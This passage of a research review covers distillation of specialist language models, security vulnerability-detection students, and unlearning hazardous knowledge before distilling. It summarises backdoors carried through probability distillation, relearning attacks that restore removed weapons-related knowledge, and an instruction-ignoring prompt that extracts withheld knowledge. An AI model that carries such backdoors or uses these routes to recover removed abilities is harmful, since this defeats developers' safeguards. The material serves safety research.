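In chemistry, the student of the fully fine-tuned teacher doubled its score on the trained tasks and lost 17 points on the general tests. The physics student had little room to improve, because Qwen3-8B already scored 90, but it still lost two thirds of its general score. The layer-selective students lost almost no general ability in either domain. In chemistry, the layer-selective student also beat Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size and scored 25.4 on the trained tasks.

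### How closely the student follows its teacher

Across all 27 pairs of scores, including those for translation, the rank correlation between teachers and students was 0.957. This overstates the resemblance, because every model scored about 90 on the physics tasks and far less on the general tests. The correlation would therefore be high even if the students had nothing in common with their particular teachers.

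To address this problem, Tu and colleagues reassigned the students to different teachers within each domain and recalculated the correlation. Fewer than 1% of the possible arrangements, counting the true one, gave a correlation as high as the one observed. In five of the nine result columns, the three students ranked in the same order as their teachers, and in the other four, only two adjacent students swapped places.

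Some students' low general scores may come from the short reasoning in their teachers' text. Only 8.9% of the fully fine-tuned chemistry teacher's responses contained a complete chain of reasoning, and these chains averaged 233 words. The layer-selective teacher completed 92.5% of its chains, which averaged 2,334 words, close to the original model's 2,476. A student trained only on very short reasoning may start to reason briefly about everything, which hurts performance in competition mathematics and programming. The students with low general scores may therefore have lost the habit of working problems out more than the ability, as some of the mathematics students seem to have. A relearning test with a few long solutions from another subject would help to show which they lost.

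The researchers also measured how far each chemistry model's predictions had drifted from those of Qwen3-8B, using the KL divergence. Full fine-tuning caused the most drift and layer-selective tuning the least, in both teachers and students. In principle, a developer could limit the drift directly by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid q)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid q)\big) \le \delta$$

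where π₀ is the original model and δ is the largest drift allowed. In practice, they added a penalty on drift to the teacher's training, with a weight λ. With λ at 0.05, the chemistry teacher scored 39.4 on the trained tasks and 30.0 on the general tests, and its student scored 37.6 and 28.6. With λ at 0.5, the teacher scored 22.4 and 36.1 and the student 24.7 and 36.2. In translation, the same change raised the student's general score from 0.5 to 43.7.

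This is good evidence that the teacher's drift affects the student, since the students' own training had no penalty. The layer-selective chemistry teacher did better than the λ = 0.5 teacher on both the trained tasks and the general tests, so a gain in one doesn't require a fixed loss in the other. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two. In translation, a LoRA variant that scales the adapter differently left the teacher with a general score of 0.7, compared with 41.4 for ordinary LoRA.

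More training text doesn't have to cause more forgetting, either. Tu and colleagues increased the text from the layer-selective chemistry teacher in steps from 50,000 examples to 360,000. The student's score on the trained tasks rose to 32.5, while its score on other chemistry questions stayed about level and its general score fell only modestly.

A repeat of the chemistry experiment with Qwen3-14B was less reassuring. The student of the fully fine-tuned teacher scored 59.1 on the trained tasks but only 3.5 on general ability, compared with 49.0 for the original model. The layer-selective teacher kept its general ability, scoring 48.9, but its student still lost much of it, scoring 29.5. The researchers describe this transfer as safe, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 19 points.

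To see whether the pattern holds between model families, they also used Intern-S1-mini, a science model with 8 billion parameters, to teach Qwen3-8B chemistry:

| Version of Intern-S1-mini | Trained tasks | Other chemistry questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 34.8 → 31.3 | 62.5 → 60.3 | 37.8 → 33.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8 → 36.9 | 54.9 → 57.0 | 22.4 → 25.9 |
| Layer-selective | 33.1 → 32.7 | 60.3 → 58.8 | 36.2 → 37.5 |

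The students again resemble their teachers. However, Intern-S1-mini is reportedly based on a Qwen3 model. If so, the two are closely related, and this is a weak test of transfer between model families. The result is still plausible, because short or careless reasoning is visible in the training text, and any model trained on it could pick it up.

### A security student and its teachers

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li et al., 2025) describes the training of a small security model in unusual detail. The model reads code, reasons about what the program could do, and decides whether it contains a flaw and, if so, of which class. Its base is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model. Its main teachers are two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which the researchers combined partly because one tends to raise false alarms and the other tends to miss flaws.

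The researchers assembled about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++ code, roughly half of them flawed, and removed samples that overlapped with the test set. Each teacher analysed each sample eight times. The researchers discarded analyses that reached the wrong verdict or ran too long, and kept the shortest of the rest.

When every attempt failed, the researchers gave the teachers written hints about that class of flaw and asked again. One hint was to check that a program validates a pointer (a reference to a location in memory) before using it. The 73 hints covered 19 classes and yielded about 30% more usable data. The student's training text did not include the hints, so the student had to learn to reach the same conclusions without them. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 condensed the analyses, and training on these summaries as well made the student's reasoning much shorter.

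Nie and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of flaws found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

VulnLLM-R scored 0.723 on Python, 0.737 on C and 0.870 on Java, which was absent from its training data. It beat both of its teachers, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong commercial models of early 2025. A student can beat its teachers because filtering removes many of their mistakes and the hints add knowledge they had failed to apply. Another table in the paper gives VulnLLM-R 0.601 on C and C++, so the scores depend a good deal on the test setup.

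The researchers say that a security model has no use for abilities such as solving mathematics problems, but they did not test whether theirs had lost them. Neither they nor the model card, UCSB-SURFI's *VulnLLM-R-7B*, report tests of general knowledge or of how the model behaves when it has a choice of actions. Keeping only answers with correct verdicts wouldn't have removed a teacher's dispositions, since Tang and Yen also kept only correct answers and their students still picked up attitudes to harm. It is therefore unclear whether VulnLLM-R lost general abilities or inherited its teacher's dispositions.

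*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a similar model from Cisco with more published tests. Cisco started from a Llama model with extra pretraining on security text and trained it on about two million examples that an agent had produced with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only a little over a quarter of the examples concerned security, while about a third were mathematics and programming. Cisco then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

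The resulting model is not narrow. It scored 68.3% on the MMLU exam, compared with 69.8% for Llama's own chat model of the same size. It looked narrower after distillation alone, when it scored 9.6% on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Reinforcement learning raised this to 54.8%, although none of the training at that stage targeted the test. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to poor instruction following. Someone testing the model before reinforcement learning could easily have mistaken this problem for a limit on its abilities.

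They also gave the model 400 harmful requests. It refused or safely handled 54.25% of them without a system prompt and 93% with one, compared with 62.75% for Llama's chat model. These results are some evidence of how safely a company could deploy the model, but little evidence of what it inherited from Gemini, because there was no control student for comparison and refusal tests did not detect the change in Tang and Yen's students.

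### Narrow or robust

Attackers have an incentive to look for flaws that existing tools miss, so a defensive model needs to cope with code unlike its training examples. Recognising an unfamiliar flaw takes reasoning about what a program does, and a student that has lost its general reasoning may fail at this. Anyone who wants a bounded security specialist therefore faces a trade-off, because a student that keeps its general reasoning is not narrow.

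The fully fine-tuned chemistry teacher produced a student that fits the first half of the dilemma. The student scored twice as high as the original model on the trained tasks, but its score on other chemistry questions fell from 60.2 to 46.1.

Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness in security when they trained a version of their student on verdicts alone, without any reasoning. They compared F1 scores on the whole test set with scores on classes of flaw that were absent from training:

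| Student | Python, all | Python, new classes | C, all | C, new classes | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Trained on unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The verdict-only student did better overall than VulnLLM-R in Python and C but much worse on new classes of flaw, so a developer who compared only the overall scores would have chosen it and missed this weakness. Learning to reason wasn't enough by itself, because the student trained on unfiltered reasoning did worst of all on new classes in C.

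These tests are not very demanding. The Python test set has only 142 samples, and 6 of its 24 classes were new. The Java programs come from Juliet, a collection of test programs whose C and C++ versions were in the training data, so the style of program was probably familiar even though the language was new.

Models trained on verdicts have done badly on harder tests. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) fine-tuned two code models to tell flawed functions from their repaired versions, which often differ by only a few lines. As the code became less like the training data, accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, towards chance. It fell most on software projects the models had never seen. One reason for such failures, according to *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient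 for Secure Code Review* (2026), is that a model can rely on clues peculiar to a dataset, such as a function's length or the names in it.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) used code from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities along with the repaired versions, so guessing would score 50%. The best of its 15 fine-tuned models scored 50.4%. One training set labelled only five classes of flaw. Models trained on it improved by 27 to 33 percentage points at naming the exact class within those five, but did not improve on other classes. This result rests on only 15 samples, so the improvement amounts to four or five more correct answers.

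The same experiment is evidence against a simple version of the dilemma. The eight models without this fine-tuning kept whatever general ability they began with, but the best of them scored only 52.1%. Keeping general ability is therefore not enough to find unfamiliar flaws, at least in models of that strength.

It may not always be necessary either. The physics student with a general score of 14.1 scored 68.5 on other physics questions, the same as the original model. Those questions came partly from school exams and may need less long reasoning than the general tests, so this is only a partial exception. But it suggests that "general reasoning" covers several abilities, and that a student can lose some and keep others. A security student needs to follow a program's logic and know how software fails, but it doesn't obviously need to know any chemistry or law. If it kept those abilities and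 lost the chemistry and law, it would be robust and usefully narrow.

VulnLLM-R might be such a student, but the published tests can't show that it is. Nie and colleagues argue that its success on new vulnerability classes comes from their training, because the original Qwen model did poorly on the task. That training could still have depended on what Qwen already knew, especially for Java, since the student's knowledge of that language can only have come from Qwen.

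### Leaving the hard cases to something else

One reply to the dilemma is that the software around the student could supply missing information, and a larger model could handle the cases the student can't. The combined system would be as general as the larger model, but the larger model's owner could keep it under control while sharing the student widely.

Missing information explains many of VulnLLM-R's errors. In one false alarm, a function checked that a file existed and then opened it. The student flagged a risk that an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. The file was probably in a protected system directory, where ordinary users can't swap files, but nothing in the function showed this.

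Nie and colleagues therefore built an agent around the student. For each function, the agent gives the student the code along three routes by which the program can reach that function, and the student can use a tool to request any other function's code by name. They trained the student to use this tool with examples from a third teacher, o3. Across five software projects, the agent found more flaws than conventional tools did, and it finished each project within an hour. It also found 15 previously unknown flaws in other widely used software.

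o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the same agent software, found somewhat more flaws than the student but raised more false alarms. In one project, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. A flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the fix changed, so a model that flags half the functions will find many flaws by luck.

Most of the flaws the student missed were in Nginx, a widely used web server, where some flaws depend on interactions between distant parts of the program. The two commercial models caught some of these without seeing the relevant code, apparently by drawing on prior knowledge of how Nginx works. The agent's search for context didn't replace this broader knowledge. *DREA* (2026) reports a related limit in another agent that searches whole code repositories. That agent did best when it could trace how data moved through a program and worst when the flaw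 was a missing safeguard, because finding that kind of flaw requires working out what should have been there.

Larger models also make mistakes. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several on 150 samples from VulnLLM-R's benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 71 of 78 flaws but raised false alarms on 26 of 72 safe samples, while a specialised security model caught 66 flaws and raised 7 false alarms. All the models misjudged some of the same samples. Newer general models may well do better, but they can only help with the cases they are given.

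For that, something has to recognise which cases are hard. Ievtushenko and colleagues offer one method, which measures how far a piece of code x is from the training data:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n \in N_k(x)} \cos\big(E(x), E(n)\big)$$

E(x) is a model's internal representation of the code, and N<sub>k</sub>(x) contains the k training samples most similar to it. On average, an unfamiliar sample scored higher than a familiar one 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A related measure predicted false alarms on repaired functions. The false-alarm rate was 9.4% for the 10% of these functions least similar to flawed training examples and 58.8% for the 10% most similar.

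That is useful for deciding which alarms to check, but weak for catching unfamiliar code. If familiar and unfamiliar scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that sent 10% of the familiar code to a larger model would send only about 35% of the unfamiliar code. The student would judge the other 65% alone, and any new flaw it marked as safe would not be checked again.

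## Removing an ability from the teacher before distilling

A student model trained for security work may fail a chemistry exam but still have its base model's chemistry knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues directly tested whether a student can keep an ability that its outputs never show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained two students to imitate a teacher that lacked a particular skill, and both imitated it almost perfectly. After a little more training, the student that started from the weights of a model with the skill quickly regained it, while the one that started from random weights did not.

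### Two students of one oracle

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge or skills from a trained model while preserving the rest. A retain set contains examples of what should stay, and a forget set contains examples of what should go. The ideal result is an oracle, a model trained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted part. Training an oracle of a large model is usually too expensive, so Lee and colleagues used models small enough to train both with and without the unwanted data.

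In the language experiment, the original model had 100 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on English. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters. The original learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The oracle's training data included addition and subtraction but no multiplication or division.

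Both students learned to match the oracle's full probabilities. One started as a copy of the original model, so it could already use Korean (or multiply), and the other started from random weights. Their training text included the subject being removed, so they learned to respond to Korean as a model never trained on it would. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero.

The researchers then trained the two students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could get at each point. At every learning rate, the student that had started as the original model recovered the forbidden skill much faster than the oracle learned it, while the random-start student was about as slow as the oracle.

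Relearning tests usually lack a comparison model like the oracle. The two students gave nearly identical answers, so no test of their answers could have told them apart. Imitating the teacher more closely wouldn't have helped the first student either, because it already matched the teacher almost exactly.

A plausible explanation is that a model that knows Korean can behave as if it doesn't by disconnecting the knowledge from its outputs, which is a smaller change than erasing it. Brief retraining then reconnects the knowledge, but a randomly initialized network has none to reconnect.

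### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers who want to remove an ability don't normally have an oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues made substitutes with three existing unlearning methods. One of them, MaxEnt, trains a model to give every token equal probability on the forget set while keeping its usual predictions on the retain set.

MaxEnt raised the language model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what it would get by guessing at random among its 256,000 tokens. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction. The unlearning took 100 steps for language and 10 for arithmetic and required labels for less than 0.01% of the training data.

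All of these models relearned the skill quickly. The researchers then distilled each one into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original training text, including the Korean. They didn't have to label the text, because the teacher's predictions on Korean taught the student almost nothing about the language. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

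How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. Another method, RMU, pushes a model's internal activations in a random direction when the model processes examples of what it should forget. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher scored only 62% on the operations it was meant to keep and 7% on the ones it was meant to lose. Its student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but still better than the teacher itself.

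Starting a student from random weights isn't enough to keep an ability out of it if the teacher still has that ability. The student can learn it from the teacher's probabilities, as the students in Hinton and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment did. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that students can acquire a teacher's knowledge of domains absent from their own data, though they often lose it when they move to another teacher.

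Training on lists of numbers can improve a student's exam score. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, a small Qwen student scored 56.3% on a science exam after training on number lists from a teacher that had been trained on science questions. The same model scored 47.4% when the lists came from an ordinary teacher instead. The student had been pretrained, so the lists may have brought out knowledge it already had. Still, a developer can't rely on unrelated training text to keep an ability out of the student.

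### Damaging the old weights instead of discarding them

Starting from random weights throws away everything the original model learned, including what the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

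Here θ<sub>suppressed</sub> is the unlearned teacher's weights, N is a set of random numbers like those used to initialize a new network, and β scales N. At α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned teacher. At α = 1, it keeps none of the teacher's weights, and if β is also 1, it starts from an ordinary random initialization.

The main experiments used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the weights rather than adding noise, which fits the researchers' finding that α affected both robustness and compute much more than β did. They distilled each damaged student until it recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had gone through the training data once.

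To compare settings, they placed each student on a scale between its unlearned teacher and a model retrained on filtered data:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

P is a model's performance on the forbidden skill after relearning. R is 0 if the student relearns the skill as easily as its teacher and 1 if it is as resistant to relearning as the filtered model. For Korean, robustness and compute rose together fairly steadily, and even α = 0.2 made the student noticeably more robust. For arithmetic, robustness improved little until α reached about 0.55.

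At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the training steps needed to retrain from scratch. The saving in computation is smaller than the step count suggests, because the teacher also has to process the text during distillation. UNDO saves far more labelling, since it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires a judgement about every document.

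*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also found that damaging the weights helps. It mixes trained weights with noise in much the same way, and the versions with noise were consistently slow to relearn randomly chosen examples.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, shrink a fine-tuned model towards its earlier weights instead of towards zero. If θ<sub>b</sub> is the model before fine-tuning, they compute

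$$\Pi(\theta) = \mathrm{Heal}_k\big(\theta - \rho(\theta - \theta_b)\big)$$

where ρ is the fraction of the fine-tuning to undo and Heal<sub>k</sub> means k steps of training on the retain set. Retraining restores what the retain set can teach, so what stays missing should have come from the forget set. Under simplifying assumptions, this moves the model a fraction ρ of the way to the oracle. The researchers extrapolate the rest and train the model to match the estimated predictions. Across their tests on facts about fictional authors, the result was on average 3.7 times closer to the oracle than the next-best method, and it stayed near the oracle under relearning attacks.

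This method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted material. A security specialist model's chemistry knowledge usually comes from the base model's pretraining, so its developer has no such copy.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They tested the model on the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They didn't have Gemma's training data, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of other text, 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens Google had used.

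That was too little to repair heavy damage. The table gives scores on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The researchers therefore used α = 0.25. UNDO made the unlearned models more resistant to relearning in both subjects, under several kinds of retraining. But rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO lost the clear advantage it had in the smaller experiments.

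Lee and colleagues reasonably blame the short distillation. In the small experiments, repairing a student at α = 0.6 took about 20% to 35% of the original training data. The same share of Gemma's data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. It is unknown whether UNDO would show the same advantage with that much data.

A damaged model might also relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) controls for this in testing a method that confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a network during pretraining. It compares its model with partly trained models that used filtered data and were equally good at general text. That model relearned the unwanted knowledge at least as slowly as the filtered ones. The Gemma students had lost about five points on MMLU, so general damage may explain some of their resistance to relearning.

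### Newer tests and attacks

No one seems to have published a repeat of the random-start experiment with a much larger model, but the finding that ordinary unlearning mostly hides abilities has held up at larger scales.

In *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), Llama models unlearned facts about fictional authors, and the researchers then retrained them on a mixture of forget and retain data. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the forgotten text a model can reproduce:

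| Model | 1 billion parameters, before → after | 3 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.064 → 0.082 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.054 → 0.755 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.082 → 0.281 |
| Selected weights deleted | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.093 → 0.195 |

Before retraining, the larger RMU model reproduced even less of the text than the oracle did, but afterward it reproduced about nine times as much. Deleting selected weights, the researchers' own method, worked better but lowered a general usefulness score by about 0.1, from around 0.6. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RMU cut the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%, and retraining on retain data alone raised it to 55.2%.

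*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that abilities removed with MaxEnt returned almost completely after 75 steps of training on 128 examples per category. Separating the abilities during pretraining was much more robust. Sharpness-aware training, which tries to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights, did poorly against strong attacks in Lee and colleagues' comparison. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found its benefits small and inconsistent.

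One result suggests that a random start may not always be necessary. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. The student was Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model that already had this knowledge, and it learned by on-policy distillation. The researchers then trained each model on school mathematics and measured its score on WMDP biology questions again:

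| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Zephyr unlearned with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Retraining accidentally restored the removed knowledge in the RMU model but not in the distilled student. That is useful to a developer whose customers will fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. But the retraining data contained no biology. Lee and colleagues retrained their students on the forbidden subject itself, and this student might well have relearned it quickly under the same test. The distilled student also scored lower than the RMU model on general tests, 51.4% against 56.9%.

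Resistance to prompts is even weaker evidence that an ability is gone. In *DUET* (2026), a model prompted to withhold its knowledge of Harry Potter scored 4.5 on questions about the books, but 37.6 after a second prompt to ignore its instructions. The second prompt raised the score of a student distilled from the withholding model only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student no longer depends on a removable prompt, but the test doesn't show whether it could quickly relearn the books.

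Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the relearning test in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds because their weights are scaled differently. The researchers compared two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Rescaling the filtered model nearly erased its apparent resistance to relearning hazardous biology, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it relearn more slowly than the filtered model had before its own rescaling.

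Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, and a model that never saw the data may still learn it quickly from a well-prepared attacker. The experiment used one simple optimiser and three runs per condition, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The effect doesn't explain the gap between Lee and colleagues' two students, which were distilled and attacked in the same way. But their attackers varied only the learning rate and never rescaled the weights, so relearning "as slow as the oracle" may be less reassuring than it sounds.

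### Text that only the teacher had memorised

Distillation loses some of what a teacher has learned even when nobody tries to remove it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student on the same passages, and trained a baseline model of the student's size without distillation.

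A passage counted as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't, the student had memorised only 18. Nearly everything the student memorised was simple, repetitive text that the baseline had memorised too.

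A student trained on the teacher's written continuations, without the probabilities, picked up 50 of the teacher's passages. That is still few, but it is 2.7 times as many as the student trained on the probabilities picked up. Most commercial distillation uses text.

Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training pushes a small model to put all its probability on the exact next token, while distillation lets it spread probability across several. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two losses are nearly the same wherever the teacher gives that token almost all the probability. The temperature of 2 probably helped by softening those predictions, and higher temperatures reduced memorisation further.

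Passages memorised by the teacher but not the baseline made up about 3% of what the Pythia student had memorised, compared with 13% for an OLMo student and 27% for a Qwen student. Borkar and colleagues also cite work on machine translation in which students typically did inherit what their teachers had memorised.

This result is mildly good news for a company worried about private documents in a teacher's training data, but it is less informative about hidden abilities. The students started from pretrained models, but the web passages were newer than the Pythia base, so the base couldn't have known them. The researchers also tested recitation but didn't check whether brief retraining would bring back the missing passages.

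### Do dispositions stay behind too?

Lee and colleagues tested skills, and nobody seems to have run their experiment on a habit such as deleting files. A randomly initialised student learns all its behaviour from the teacher, so it would presumably copy any habit the teacher shows during distillation. To prevent this, the developer would have to know about the habit and suppress it in the teacher before distilling.

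Starting the student from random weights should at least weaken the transfer of traits through meaningless data, since Tang and colleagues found that preferences transfer only weakly between models with different initial weights. UNDO may protect less against this, because its student starts from a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights.

Training on probabilities also risks passing on backdoors. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that refusal backdoors passed most strongly this way. One Gemma student refused 85.5% of requests containing the trigger after learning from probabilities, compared with 1.5% after learning from text. Lee and colleagues' method uses probabilities, so it might remove a dangerous skill while passing on a backdoor.

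Another experiment by Shang and colleagues comes closest to testing dispositions. The teacher was SafeLM, a small model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web text before pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. After further training on school mathematics, the student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests. The rate was 14.2% for the same model with standard safety training and 0.8% for SafeLM after the same safety training.

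So the student had acquired some of its teacher's caution. The researchers then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data. Once these made up 20% or more, the student was no safer than the model with standard safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer than both. This resembles the oracle experiment, with a tendency to comply instead of knowledge of Korean. The student imitated a cautious teacher, but its old tendency may have survived in its starting weights. Imperfect distillation could also explain the result, and testing a student trained from random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

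### The cost for a domain specialist

Specialists such as Antares and VulnLLM-R are like the student that started as the original model. Nothing in their security training pushes them to erase what their base models had learned, and even perfect imitation of a narrow teacher might leave that knowledge easy to recover.

Starting the student from random weights would avoid this, but the student would then have to learn language and programming from the teacher as well as security. Lee and colleagues trained each randomly initialized student for as many steps as the original model took. For a small modern base model, that could mean trillions of tokens, compared with the 13,000 code samples used to train VulnLLM-R. Few developers of specialists could afford this, and those who could would lose much of the cost advantage that makes small specialists attractive.

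The companies that make base models are better placed to remove an ability before distilling. Some already distil their small general models from larger ones, and Lee and colleagues argue that adding an unlearning step beforehand would add little to the cost. Developers could then build many specialists from the same base model without repeating the unlearning.

Such a base would lack only the abilities its maker had thought to put in a forget set. A company that can collect examples of weapons biology would still struggle to collect examples of everything a security model doesn't need. A specialist built on this base could lack a few dangerous skills but remain a generalist in every other subject. Removing those skills may be enough for many safety purposes.

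## Making a narrow model by training, pruning or distilling

A developer can specify only what a specialist should have, rather than list everything it should lack. The developer can train a new model on the wanted subject alone, or take a general model and cut away whatever the subject doesn't use. Michaud and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tried both and ran into a problem with each. They also found tentative evidence that cutting down a general model works better than distilling a small one.

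### Skills that depend on simpler skills

The researchers designed an artificial problem, compositional multitask sparse parity, to control how one skill depends on others. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few are control bits, which select some of the remaining task bits. The answer is the parity of the selected bits, which is 1 if they include an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

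Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. A selects the first, third and fourth task bits, and B selects the other three:

| Control bits switched on | Selected task bits | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | All six | 4 | 0 |

The network must learn from examples which task bits each control bit selects. A task with one control bit on is atomic, and a task with several on is composite. The answer to a composite of two atomic tasks is the parity of their answers, so a network that can already do both needs only one more step.

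The main experiment used four control bits, each selecting four of 64 task bits, so the composite answer depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained small networks from 40 random starting points. When the data contained the atomic tasks and the composite task in equal parts, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples. The failed networks had apparently seen more composite examples than the successful ones, since composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixed data.

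Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. The atomic tasks let a network find the bits four at a time. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of neurons learns the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, even with the same number of parameters. But the atomic tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, so combining parities in a second layer can't fully explain the benefit.

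If real skills depend on each other like this, a model trained only on difficult security flaws might never learn to find them, because it would first need to learn what a loop does. But every simpler task in the experiment was part of the composite one, so the result doesn't suggest that a security model needs to learn chemistry. Real training data also tends to mix easy and hard examples, and a large collection of code contains plenty of simple loops. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text.

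### Skills that share neurons

If broad training is necessary, a developer can still try to remove the unneeded skills afterwards by pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. For each neuron g, the researchers measured how much deleting it changed the average loss on the wanted task:

$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{without } g})]\,\big|$$

The networks had learned two composite skills, each built from its own three atomic tasks. The researchers then deleted neurons from the lowest score up, aiming to keep only one of the two skills.

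The skills had no task bits in common, but some neurons mattered to both. In the relearning test mentioned earlier, part of the unwanted skill often came back, even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill. Results varied with the random starting point, and in some networks the skills were separate enough for pruning to remove the unwanted one.

To separate the skills, the researchers trained the networks further on the wanted task with a group-lasso penalty:

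$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The more common penalty on squared weights pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The pull is 10λ on a neuron with weights 3 and 4, but only 0.1λ on one with weights 0.03 and 0.04. The group lasso pulls both neurons towards zero with the same strength, λ. If a neuron contributes too little to the task to offset this pull, all its weights shrink to zero together.

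After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. A capability bound requires this result, but these were tiny networks whose two skills shared no components. Chemistry and software security share at least the English language, and probably a good deal of reasoning.

### Pruning against distillation

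Michaud and colleagues next compared ways of making a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of test digits correctly. They pruned it with the group lasso and, separately, by deleting the neurons they estimated to matter least and then retraining. They also distilled it into smaller networks and trained others from scratch.

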